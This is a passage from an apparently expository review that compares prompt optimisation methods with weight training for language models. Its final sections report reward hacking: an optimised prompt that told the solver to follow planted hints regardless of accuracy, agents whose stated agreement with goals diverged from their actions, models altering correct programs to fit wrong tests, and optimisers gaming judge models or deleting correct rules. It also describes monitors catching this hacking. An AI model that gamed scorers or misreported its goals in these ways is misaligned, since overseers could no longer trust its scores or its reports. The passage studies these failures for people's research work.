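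The preprint covered only these four tasks, and GEPA's average margin was 10 points. The version that Agrawal and colleagues published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026 adds two sets of maths problems, AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math, which lower the average to 6 points. It also reports a largest margin of 19 points, compared with 20% in the preprint's summary. On AIME 2025, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. Judging from the published average, the two methods were within about four points of each other on LiveBench-Math. GRPO's lead on AIME is weak evidence because it comes from 30 problems with five answers each, but the maths results don't support a general advantage for prompts.

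GEPA used fewer rollouts than GRPO however they are counted, but the two methods' figures aren't directly comparable. GEPA's figures stop at the point where it found its best prompt, while GRPO's cover the whole run. But GEPA's figures include the rollouts it spent on validation, and GRPO's 24,000 don't. If only the rollouts used for learning are counted, GEPA needed between 79 and 737 on the four tasks in the table. It matched GRPO's best validation scores after 306 to 1,179 rollouts in total.

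On GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights are not public, GEPA raised the four-task average from 52.7 to 67.0.

### Lessons from groups of answers

Training-Free GRPO, the $18 method from the first section, also learns from groups of answers. In the maths experiments in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the solver answers each of 100 problems five times, and a grader marks the answers. If a group has both right and wrong answers, the model summarises each attempt, works out why some succeeded and writes a short lesson. It then uses the new lessons to add, delete or modify entries in a list that goes into the solver's prompt. The system makes three passes over the problems, updates the list once per pass and generates about 1,500 rollouts in total.

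The next table puts these results beside those of four systems that trained the weights of Qwen2.5-32B. All the systems could run code. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at each of the AIME problems:

| Method | Model | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |
| Lessons in the prompt | Qwen3-32B | $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
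| Lessons in the prompt | Qwen2.5-72B | $3 | 13.5 → 14.9 | 9.6 → 11.4 |
| Weight training (ReTool) | Qwen2.5-32B | $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |
| Weight training (AFM) | Qwen2.5-32B | $10,000 | 29.6 → 66.7 | 23.1 → 59.8 |
| Weight training (SimpleTIR) | Qwen2.5-32B | $20,000 | 29.6 → 59.9 | 23.1 → 49.2 |
| Weight training (ZeroTIR) | Qwen2.5-32B | $20,000 | 29.6 → 56.7 | 23.1 → 33.3 |

DeepSeek beat every trained model even before it had any lessons, so its final scores mostly reflect the choice of model. Weight training produced larger gains, adding between 10 and 37 points, while lessons added between 1.4 and 5.9. The comparison did not include DeepSeek with trained weights or Qwen2.5-32B with lessons.

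The ablations suggest that practice and comparison both matter. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek scored 67.9 with no lessons and 67.3 with lessons it wrote without practising. It scored 69.3 with lessons drawn from only one attempt per problem, 68.9 with lessons drawn from groups of attempts but no answer key, and 73.3 with the full method. However, the full method's 5.4-point gain over no lessons is equal to only 1.6 problems.

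Lessons are easy to swap, an advantage that doesn't depend on the base model. Training on maths lowered the score of ReTool's model on a web-search benchmark from 31.9% to 18.3%. With lessons, a builder can use a different list for each kind of task. Training-Free GRPO raised DeepSeek's score on the same benchmark from 63.2% to 67.8% with a list learned from web searches. The method didn't help QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, which scored 25.5% with lessons and 27.5% without on a subset of 51 questions, a difference of one question.

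### When differences between prompts vanish in the noise

Prompt search can only work if it can tell a better prompt from a worse one. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain why this is so much easier on some tasks than on others. A prompt's measured score varies because answers are partly random, and scores also differ because some prompts really are better. For N prompts, the expected variance of the measured scores is

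(N − 1)/N² × Σ σ_n² + (1/N) × Σ (p_n − p̄)²

where p_n is the true accuracy of prompt n on the practice questions, p̄ is the average of these accuracies, and σ_n² is the variance that random answers add to the measured score of prompt n. The first term is noise and the second is the signal. With K questions and M answers to each, σ_n² is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, divided by K × M.

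If a solver has a 50% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly and answers each once, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 points. If the prompts' true accuracies typically differ by 2 points, the search picks prompts mostly by luck. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 points takes 625 answers per prompt, or 10,000 for one round with 16 prompts.

Gao and colleagues compared the differences between prompts with the noise, using 16 prompts and 128 answers to each question. The differences between prompts were larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller on AIME. They then used a variant of GRPO to train a model to write better prompts, keeping the solver's weights fixed. This improved results on IFBench but not on the full set of 30 AIME problems from 2024. The same was true of GEPA.

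Using more questions reduces the noise, but on AIME it also shrinks the differences between sensible prompts' average scores, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another. On IFBench, a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with the others, so the differences are more likely to remain.

The p1 method therefore looks for a few practice questions on which prompts make a clear difference. It tries a set of candidate prompts many times on every question, subtracts the estimated noise from the variation between prompts, and keeps the two questions with the most variation left. The next table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. HMMT is another mathematics competition. For IFBench, the table shows p1's best result, which used 16 practice questions instead of two.

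| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 | 35.0 |
| GEPA | 46.9 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 27.1 | 39.1 |
| Trained prompt writer, all questions | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 | 39.5 |
| p1 | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 | 37.4 |

Two practice problems produced a remarkable gain of 7 points on AIME 2025, but this was the best of several attempts. Another highly ranked pair raised the score by 3.1 points. Used alone, one problem raised it by 0.8 points and another lowered it by 2.1. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the two pairs produced gains of 1.4 and 0.5 points. On IFBench, p1 did worse than the methods that used all the questions, so filtering makes sense only when questions favour different prompts.

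The winning prompt tells the solver to be verbose and write down its raw thoughts, including dead ends, doubts and backtracking. It contains no mathematics. The runner-up tells the solver to sound like a confused human who makes wrong calculations. Both prompts probably help mainly by making a model that normally answers directly reason for longer. Comparing them with other prompts at equal answer length would test this.

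GEPA's prompt for the same solver was full of content from the practice problems. It included a worked solution to a geometry problem from AIME 2024 and ended with an instruction that the final answer must be 23, which is the answer to that problem. The earlier checklist's search for copied answers would have caught this.

Signal and noise may also explain why GRPO beat GEPA on AIME. Differences between answers to the same question are noise for a prompt search, but GRPO learns from them. If a solver gets a problem right in three of eight attempts, GRPO can reinforce the correct attempts even if no prompt changes that rate.

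Prompts can still raise mathematics scores substantially when the answer format is the problem. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% (p = 0.0047). The new prompt instructs the model to give only the boxed answer and to use exact values instead of decimals. These rules turned answers that almost matched the expected ones into exact matches. A hand-written prompt gained 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. The GEPA result comes from a single run, so another run might produce a smaller gain.

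A bad prompt can also lower accuracy far more than a good one raises it. *GEPA* used its search to look for harmful prompts and found one that cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10% by mixing trivia about honey and dolphins with the format rules. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the format rule instead of filling in its answer. So prompts make little difference on AIME only when all of them are sensible.

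### Was the weight training any good?

GRPO gained only 1 point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts and lost 1 point on IFBench. These tasks may suit prompts, or GRPO may have hardly learned. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. GRPO can clearly gain more than 1 point, but the tasks and model in that paper were different, so it wouldn't necessarily gain as much on HotpotQA.

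Several details of GEPA's comparison could have weakened GRPO's results. Agrawal and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter and set the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, to 0.00001. They ran 500 steps of 48 rollouts and report accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. If "step" means the same thing in both places, the run made only 25 updates.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) trained adapters for a larger Qwen model with a learning rate 10 to 20 times higher than that of the weight-training baseline GEPA was compared with. The best rate depends on the model and the rest of the set-up, so this doesn't prove that the baseline learned too slowly. Adapters can also cause problems. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that GRPO with adapters was unstable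 in preliminary tests, so its final runs trained all the weights.

Agrawal and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings by hand. They also repeated the comparison on a simpler version of HoVer, this time training all the weights, and GEPA's lead was similar. This is the best evidence that the adapter didn't cause the gap, though it covers only one task. A stronger test would give both methods the same tuning budget and keep training until GRPO's validation score stops rising.

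GEPA used the grader's comments, while GRPO used only the score. GEPA is designed to use those comments, so this isn't unfair, but the result may not carry over to a task where the grader returns only pass or fail. Prompt search can also draw on a stronger model. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the prompts for the much smaller Qwen solver. Such prompts contain some of the stronger model's knowledge, which isn't available to GRPO on the solver alone.

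Calls to the model that reflects on failures add little to GEPA's cost. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA made 17 to 90 of these calls per task. On HotpotQA it made 64, about one for every hundred rollouts. Each call may be long because it includes several full records, but even if each were ten times as long as a rollout, the calls would add only about a tenth to the cost at the same price per token.

The choice between the methods isn't exclusive, either. Tiwari and colleagues combine GEPA's prompts with reinforcement learning in what they call Fast-Slow Training.

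### When a longer prompt costs more than training

Training is mostly a one-off cost, while the solver has to read its instructions on every question. If a training run costs T, a prompt search costs P, the instructions add L tokens to each question and an input token costs c, the two options cost the same after

N = (T − P) / (L × c)

questions. Agrawal told VentureBeat's *GEPA optimizes LLMs without costly reinforcement learning* that GRPO took 24 hours and about $300 of GPU time on one question-answering system, while GEPA took about three hours and less than $20. Take T = $300 and P = $20, and assume that

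- the instructions add 2,000 tokens to each question
- input costs $0.10 per million tokens
- the trained model costs the same per token to run
- both systems are equally accurate and write answers of the same length

The instructions then cost $0.0002 per question, and N = 280 / 0.0002, or 1.4 million questions. The trained model becomes cheaper after two weeks at 100,000 questions a day, but only after nearly four years at 1,000 a day, by which time the builder will probably have changed models.

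The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Questions before training is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 million |
| The instructions add 20,000 tokens | 140,000 |
| The instructions add 20,000 tokens, and caching cuts their price by 90% | 1.4 million |
| The training run costs $10,000 | 50 million |

The assumption of equal running costs often fails. A trained model may need its own GPUs, which cost money even when idle. In the figures for Training-Free GRPO, ReTool's trained model ran on four GPUs that cost $2 an hour in total and could solve 400 problems an hour, or half a cent per problem. DeepSeek with lessons cost about 2 cents per problem through an API. At full use, ReTool would recover its $10,000 training cost after about 665,000 problems. Below 100 problems an hour, it never would, because the GPUs would cost more than the API. Much of the difference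 per problem comes from DeepSeek's greater size, not from the lessons.

Instructions also change the length of the answers, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. GEPA's prompt for MATH-500 cut the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, that saving pays for about 1,500 tokens of instructions. A prompt like p1's, which tells the solver to write down every dead end, is likely to make answers longer.

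## Where weight training does better, and what combining the two gives

GEPA doesn't beat reinforcement learning in every comparison. Tiwari and colleagues tried prompt search, weight training and a combination of the two on Qwen3-8B, and weight training beat prompt search by about 10 points. Lakshya Agrawal led the work on GEPA and is also a lead author of this study, so the result doesn't come from sceptics of prompt editing.

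In one of the tasks, CodeIO, the model predicts what a Python function will return. In another, HoVer-hard, it reads a claim and a summary of a first search, then writes one query that has to find the remaining Wikipedia articles. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no training | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA prompt alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
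| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Fast-Slow Training | 43.7 | 22.9 |

In the GEPA study, the prompt scored higher than GRPO on HoVer. The two studies used different versions of the task, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they also trained for different lengths. Reinforcement learning had used more than 280,000 rollouts by the point of comparison on CodeIO, against 24,000 in the GEPA study, which supports the suspicion that GRPO hadn't finished learning in the GEPA study. A builder who can run only a few thousand rollouts may still do better with a prompt.

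### How Fast-Slow Training works

Fast-Slow Training (FST) treats prompts as the part of the system that learns quickly and weights as the part that learns slowly. With Φ for a small set of prompts, it looks for the θ and Φ that maximise

J(θ, Φ) = E[r(x, y)], where x ~ D, φ ~ U(Φ) and y ~ π_θ(· | x, φ)

This is the average reward when a question x comes from the training data D, the system picks a prompt φ at random from the set, and the model answers. FST improves the two parts in turn:

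1. Take the next six batches of training questions.
2. Run GEPA on them with the current weights, and keep four or eight prompts that do well on different questions. GPT-5.2 reads the failures and proposes the edits.
3. Train the weights for six steps on the same batches. Each question gets eight rollouts, shared equally among the prompts, and all eight rewards go into one calculation of advantages.
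4. Return to step 1 with the new weights and prompts.

Using several prompts in step 3 helps with questions that the model never solves under its original prompt, because one right answer under a new prompt gives the group a signal. Tiwari and colleagues showed this with a puzzle about finding a 20-node path through a graph, where 24 of the 25 branches at the start are dead ends. The untrained model failed all 50 test puzzles, with 16 attempts at each. With reinforcement learning alone, its success rate stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With FST, it began to improve around step 50, because the written feedback identified where a path had gone wrong.

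FST matched reinforcement learning's best score in a third of the steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and in about 70% of the steps on a set of maths problems. GEPA also uses rollouts, so the reduction in total rollouts was smaller, at 51% on the first two tasks and 16% on maths. On CodeIO, each FST step took about twice as long, so FST reached that score in about a third less time.

Running GEPA every 48 training steps instead of every six cut its share of the rollouts from 41.6% to 6.0%, but accuracy on CodeIO fell from 42.8% to 39.9%. Small edits to the current prompt worked better than complete rewrites, as they did for ACE's instruction lists.

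### How high the ceilings are

A score at one moment depends on when training stops, so Tiwari and colleagues also fitted a curve to each run and estimated where it would level off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, C the amount of training and A the ceiling. C_mid is the point where the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. These are the fitted ceilings, in per cent:

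| Task | Reinforcement learning | FST |
|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Mathematics | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| HoVer-hard | 17.3 | 25.0 |

The HoVer-hard figures are doubtful. Reinforcement learning reached 19.7% at its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), above its supposed ceiling of 17.3%. A run's best checkpoint is partly luck, but the measured gap between the methods was 3.2 points instead of 7.7 on HoVer-hard, and 2.3 instead of 4.4 on CodeIO. Shorter runs on HoVer-hard gave fitted gaps of 2.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.4 for the 32-billion-parameter version. So the combination probably adds two or three points on these tasks, and the gain doesn't seem to shrink with a larger model.

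FST also used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the solver, while reinforcement learning alone did not. Some of the gap may therefore come from GPT-5.2's knowledge.

### Weights and prompts that depend on each other

To see which half of FST does the work, Tiwari and colleagues tested the trained weights and the evolved prompts separately:

| Weights | Prompt | HoVer-hard | CodeIO |
|---|---|---|---|
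| Untrained | Evolved | 10.6 | |
| From FST | Original | 11.6 | 25.1 |
| From FST | Evolved | 21.2 | 43.1 |
| From reinforcement learning | Original | 16.4 | 38.1 |
| From reinforcement learning | GEPA prompt added afterwards | 19.3 | 39.3 |

On HoVer-hard, FST's prompt and weights each score about 11% alone, and together they score 21.2%. The weights' score alone understates what weight training can do, because these weights were trained with the evolved prompts and then tested without them. Weights from ordinary reinforcement learning, trained without those prompts, score 16.4%. On CodeIO, FST scores 18 points lower when its prompt is removed. Anyone who deploys an FST model therefore has to keep its prompt, and can't freely replace it either. With a prompt that GEPA had written for the untrained model, the FST weights scored 17.9% on HoVer-hard, compared with 21.2% with their own prompt.

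On maths, almost all of the gain came from training the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. This fits GRPO's small lead on AIME and the finding that sensible prompts differ little there. But Tiwari and colleagues used a different starting model for maths, because Qwen3-8B was already close to its limit on the maths benchmarks. They built it by fine-tuning the raw version on worked solutions. It followed instructions less well than the standard model, so an instruction to check for off-by-one errors, say, may have had little effect. The experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the model.

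Two earlier methods also optimised both prompts and weights. BetterTogether, from 2024, alternated prompt optimisation with fine-tuning, but its prompt optimisers didn't use written feedback. mmGRPO optimised the prompt once, froze it and then applied reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues ran mmGRPO's recipe as a baseline, and it did no better than reinforcement learning alone. The optimised prompt helped early in training, but the model eventually learned the same things through reinforcement learning. Giving GEPA the same budget it gets in a full FST run didn't help.

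Optimising the prompt after training worked better, adding 2.9 points on HoVer-hard and 1.2 on CodeIO. This is much simpler than FST and gets more than halfway to its score on HoVer-hard, so a builder with a trained model should try it first.

### Using prompts to train a maths solver

Prompts can help train a maths solver even if the finished solver doesn't need them. *P^2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to get past problems that are too hard for GRPO. A problem counts as hard if the model solves it in at most one of six rollouts. After each pass through the training problems, GEPA searches for prompts that help with the hard ones, and the model tries them again with those prompts.

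The model samples rollouts with the helpful prompt φ, from π_θ(y | x, φ), but the update changes π_θ(y | x), the distribution without the prompt, so the model learns to produce the successful solution from the question alone. The update skips any token whose probability depends too much on the prompt, such as one more than 100 times less likely without it.

With 5,000 training problems and Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 63.0% over six maths benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for GRPO with the same number of rollouts and 45.9% for the untrained model. The method beat GRPO in all six combinations of model and training set, by 3.9 to 8.2 points over GRPO's standard setting. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because GRPO's results were erratic. On one training set, its average fell from 60.5% to 56.4% when it got more rollouts per problem.

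These gains don't require a stronger model. The best results came when the untrained solver wrote the prompts itself. Prompts from Kimi-K2, a much larger model, led to lower scores in all six combinations, perhaps because the resulting solutions were harder for the solver to learn from.

Removing the prompt φ for the update, which changes π_θ(y | x, φ) to π_θ(y | x), is essential. When Lu and colleagues kept the prompt during the update and removed it only for the test, the average fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, below GRPO's 60.5%. The model had come to depend on the prompt, as FST's weights did.

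### Forgetting and later learning

Training on one task can damage a model's other abilities. FST changes the model less than reinforcement learning does. Tiwari and colleagues measured the change with KL divergence, which compares two models' next-token probabilities. At the same reward, FST's divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower than reinforcement learning's.

They present this as protection against forgetting, but their most direct test found no difference between methods. They trained models on HoVer, CodeIO and physics questions in turn, for 200 steps each. At the end, every method still scored 44% to 46% on HoVer.

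The methods differed in how well they learned the next task:

| Method | CodeIO after all three stages (%) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4 |
| The same, with old questions mixed in | 19.1 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 20.2 |
| The same, with a new GEPA prompt at the start of each task | 34.2 |
| FST | 40.6 |

Using a new prompt for each task accounts for about two-thirds of FST's advantage, but it requires knowing when the task changes, and FST does not require this. With the tasks in reverse order, FST again did much better than reinforcement learning on CodeIO (37.1% against 23.8%), but reinforcement learning did better on HoVer, the last task (49.0% against 45.6%).

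In another test, the models trained first on maths, then with ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard. The model that had learned maths through reinforcement learning stayed near 0% on HoVer-hard for all 400 steps, while the one that had used FST learned almost as well as a model with no earlier training. When the first subject was physics, the gap was much smaller, at 19.9% against 24.2%. This matters mainly to builders who plan to train the same weights on several tasks.

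### Storing each lesson in an adapter

Researchers were training models to correct themselves before these methods appeared. In 2024, Google DeepMind's SCoRe used reinforcement learning to improve a model's second attempt at a question, made without outside feedback, and gave a bonus reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. It taught the model to revise its answers in general and stored no separate lessons.

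Self-Direction, the method that Kansal and colleagues published in October 2026, stores one lesson per failure, each in its own adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapter changes it to

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller than W. For a W with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, which has 25 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter needs a B of 5,000 by 16 and an A of 16 by 5,000, or 160,000 numbers in total. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training changes only B, and unloading the adapter restores the original model exactly.

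The agent uses its adapters as follows:

1. The unchanged model attempts the task.
2. If a grader or user reports a failure, a router turns the task description into an embedding and compares it with the descriptions stored alongside earlier adapters.
3. If one is similar enough, the system loads that adapter. Otherwise, it trains a new one on examples that the model writes from its failed attempt, which takes about eight minutes in all.
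4. The model tries again with the adapter. If it still fails, the system unloads the adapter and the original model makes one last attempt.

On GAIA, this raised the success rate from 38.8% to 55.8% (from 64 to 92 of the 165 tasks). Putting the same reflections in the prompt scored 10.3 points lower, and collecting them in a shared text file also did worse than the adapters.

Much of the 17-point gain comes from retrying. Three plain attempts add 10.9 points, so the lessons add about 6. Of the 28 recovered tasks, seven were solved on the last attempt, which ran with no adapter loaded. If the version with reflections in the prompt had no extra attempt like this, the adapters account for only about 6 points of the 10.3-point gap between the two versions.

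Splitting the lessons across separate adapters also mattered more than storing them in weights. A single adapter trained on all the lessons recovered 16.7% of failures, about the same as the text file (18.1%), while the full method recovered 27.7%. Deliberately loading the least relevant adapter cut recovery to 9.6%, less than one plain retry achieved, so the method depends on accurate routing.

These results are for tasks the agent had just failed. Kansal and colleagues tested transfer to unseen tasks by training 28 adapters on easy GAIA tasks, freezing them and using them on 86 harder tasks. Success rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, a gain of nine tasks, while one plain retry would have added about two. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office-style tasks, three adapters from one category fixed three of six failures in another.

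A larger test had weaker results. As the agent worked through GAIA in random order, the router applied old adapters to 282 later failures and fixed 41, or 14.5%. In the main experiment, each plain retry fixed roughly 9% of failures. The lessons seem to transfer, but their advantage over retrying is modest.

Self-Direction sends only failed tasks to an adapter, so it can't turn right answers into wrong ones. But this requires detecting failures, which is easy on a benchmark and often hard in ordinary use.

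### Moving prompt text into the weights

A builder who already has a good instruction list can train the model to behave as if the list were still in the prompt. This is called context distillation. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use two copies of the model. The student answers a question without the list. The teacher, which has the list in its prompt, gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer. Training then reduces the average difference

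(1/|y|) × Σ_t KL( π_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, φ, y_<t) )

where |y| is the length of the answer and y_<t is the part before token t. Older versions trained the student on answers that the teacher had written. Here the student learns from its own answers, including its mistakes.

The lessons came from the model's own solutions, without an answer key. Frozen Lake, the second task below, is a small text game about crossing a grid with holes in it.

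| Set-up | Maths, Qwen3-8B (%) | Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 75.0 | 6.3 |
| Lessons in the prompt | 77.6 | 20.2 |
| Older distillation | 78.5 | 22.9 |
| Distillation from the student's own answers | 79.7 | 26.5 |

The student does better than the prompt it learned from partly because it trained on extra questions. Ye and colleagues also saved the weights every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the trained models' scores. It is safer to conclude that distillation kept the benefit of the lessons and removed the need to read them. Scores on a separate test of following instructions hardly changed.

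Distillation can also carry lessons between models. Ye and colleagues found that pasting lessons from Qwen3-8B into the prompts of smaller Qwen models lowered their accuracy, but distilling the 8B model, with the lessons in its prompt, into the smaller models improved them.

The drawback is that a builder can't delete a single instruction once it has been trained into the weights. *RoDeL* (2026) describes a set-up that keeps the distilled text in an adapter on top of a frozen model, so a builder can at least remove all of it at once. Distillation is also limited by what the prompt can teach. When Tiwari and colleagues replaced FST's reinforcement learning with distillation from an evolved prompt, the model did better on HoVer than with the prompt alone but stayed well below FST.

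### Training the model that writes the prompt

Weight training can also help when the solver's weights are unavailable, by improving a different model. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The writer receives ten questions with the solver's reasoning, the solver's answers and the correct answers, and produces one prompt for the whole benchmark. Its reward is the solver's accuracy on those ten questions with the new prompt. After that, the solver works without the writer.

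The next table shows the solver's test accuracy in per cent. Each of the first three benchmarks has its own trained writer. None of these writers trained on JustLogic, where the trained-writer figure is the range across all three.

| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata (puzzles) | BBEH (reasoning) | PlanBench (planning) | JustLogic (deduction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 9B model, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
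| The trained 9B model | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0–54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |

The trained writer also beat GEPA and TextGrad on Enigmata and BBEH, although both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol to write prompts and a validation set to choose the best one. On JustLogic, GEPA was far ahead at 65.5%. So for a new task, searching for a prompt on that task still works better than using a writer trained on other tasks.

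The prompts transferred well to gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, which gained 12.3 points on Enigmata. GPT-5 nano gained 1.2 points on average, and three other models lost between 1.7 and 3.4 points, although the writer had seen their mistakes too.

One of the learned prompts tells the solver not to guess, to write out every step and not to lower its effort on hard problems. The solver was running at its lowest reasoning setting, and Singhal and colleagues had chosen benchmarks where a higher setting helps a lot. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, as with p1's prompts, so the higher setting is worth trying before training anything. Training the writer is also a large job. The writer produced 12,800 prompts per benchmark, so the solver had to answer up to 128,000 questions, even with one attempt at each.

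### Choosing between them

Weight training requires access to the model's weights. Even with access, it makes sense to start with the prompt, since writing a good one by hand takes an hour and a prompt search costs a few dollars to a few tens of dollars. If accuracy is still too low, the next step depends on why the remaining problems fail. Failures that share a cause, such as a misread field or a missing search term, suggest more work on the prompt, while weight training has more to offer when each problem fails for its own reason, as in competition maths.

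| | Instructions in the prompt | Weight training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to weights** | None needed | Open weights or a fine-tuning service | The same as for weight training |
| **Number of graded examples** | 10 to 100 to learn from, and several hundred to test small gains | Thousands for reinforcement learning, or a single failure for an adapter | Thousands |
| **Strength of the base model** | It can do the task but gets the format, facts or procedure wrong | It succeeds sometimes, or follows instructions poorly | It almost never succeeds, so it needs a better prompt before there is anything to reward |
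| **Type of task** | Output formats, tool rules, recurring facts | Maths and other tasks where each problem needs its own reasoning | Search or code tasks where a few more points justify the cost |
| **Need to reverse a change** | Delete the instruction | Unload the adapter, or go back to saved weights | Restore the weights and their prompt together |

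## Reviewing instructions a model has written for itself

Deleting a bad instruction takes seconds, but someone first has to notice that it is bad. A reviewer can read each new instruction, look up the critique behind it, and delete it without changing the others. This is rarely possible when lessons are stored in a model's weights.

Reading an instruction may not reveal its effect, because the solver may ignore it or score higher for a reason unrelated to its wording.

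### Finding a trick by reading the prompt

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA and reinforcement learning on tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the scorer gave credit for following the hint.

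One kind of hint was a piece of code that looked like the answer checker. GEPA's best prompt for this version included an instruction to find such code and choose its answer "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". The solver followed 98% of the hints and scored 0.90, but got only 38% of the questions right.

Anyone reading that prompt would see the problem at once. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned such tricks less consistently in their written reasoning. A monitoring model therefore caught more of the hacking from GEPA's prompts than from the trained models' reasoning. When another model deleted the lines describing the trick, hacking fell and true performance rose. In the main experiments, that model had information about which trick to look for, which a reviewer often won't have.

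Many lines in a long prompt do nothing, which makes the important ones harder to find. Biddulph and Carroll had a model cut the prompt above from 742 characters to 208, and its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Shortening a prompt before reviewing it is therefore worth trying.

These results probably overstate somewhat the advantage of reading prompts to detect hacking. In most runs, the researchers asked the optimiser to look for hacks, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest any. They also chose tricks that need no written reasoning, so the trained models could use them without mentioning them. In rare cases, a prompt caused hacking without describing it. A prompt can also leave out a trick that the solver already uses. In an early version of a word puzzle that asked for self-criticism, the solver rarely criticised its answers under any prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't have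 to discourage self-criticism.

### Instructions that work differently from how they read

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use the lessons in their memory. They corrupted some lessons and replaced others with irrelevant ones or strings of symbols. In a system whose memory held only lessons, removing them lowered success on web tasks, but altering their content made little difference. Agents relied much more on full records of past attempts.

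ExpeL answered 62 of 100 multi-step questions correctly with its real insights and 64 when symbols replaced them. A builder can run the same check by replacing one instruction with filler of the same length. If the score doesn't change, the instruction's content probably isn't helping.

The solver's statements about its goals can't replace this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents often sent messages suggesting agreement with the goal in their system prompt while their actions drifted from it. GPT-5 mini stopped drifting when the prompt was more explicit, so unclear wording may explain some of these cases.

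An instruction can also work for a reason other than the stated one. Melcer and colleagues traced the rule against answering "unknown" to a mistaken critique. They call its effect prevalence hacking, because it depends on how rarely "unknown" is correct in that dataset. The same rule would probably do harm on puzzles where "unknown" is often correct. A reviewer who knew the puzzles could have predicted that by reading the rule, but not by looking at its score.

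### Feedback loops that chase the score

A model can start gaming a scorer without any change to its weights. Pan and colleagues (2024) called this in-context reward hacking, in which feedback in the prompt leads the model to pursue a measured score at the expense of the intended goal. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which one model kept revising its output to satisfy another model's evaluation. The score could keep rising while the true quality fell.

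In *COBALT* (2026), even recent models still often changed correct programs to fit wrong test results. When a system edits its own prompt, a similar mistake can affect every later task instead of just one program.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several such cases from months of running prompt optimisers, mostly on contract review:

- A judge model compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with set phrases full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.
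- A data error had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge marked it wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt.
- An optimiser that was meant to improve a judge replaced its scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. This happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings had been, and the system chose the empty rubric as the best version.

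Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each result comes from a single run. The 23.1% and 80.0% also seem to be based on different numbers of cases, so the size of that jump is uncertain. The failures are easier to believe, because the edits show what went wrong.

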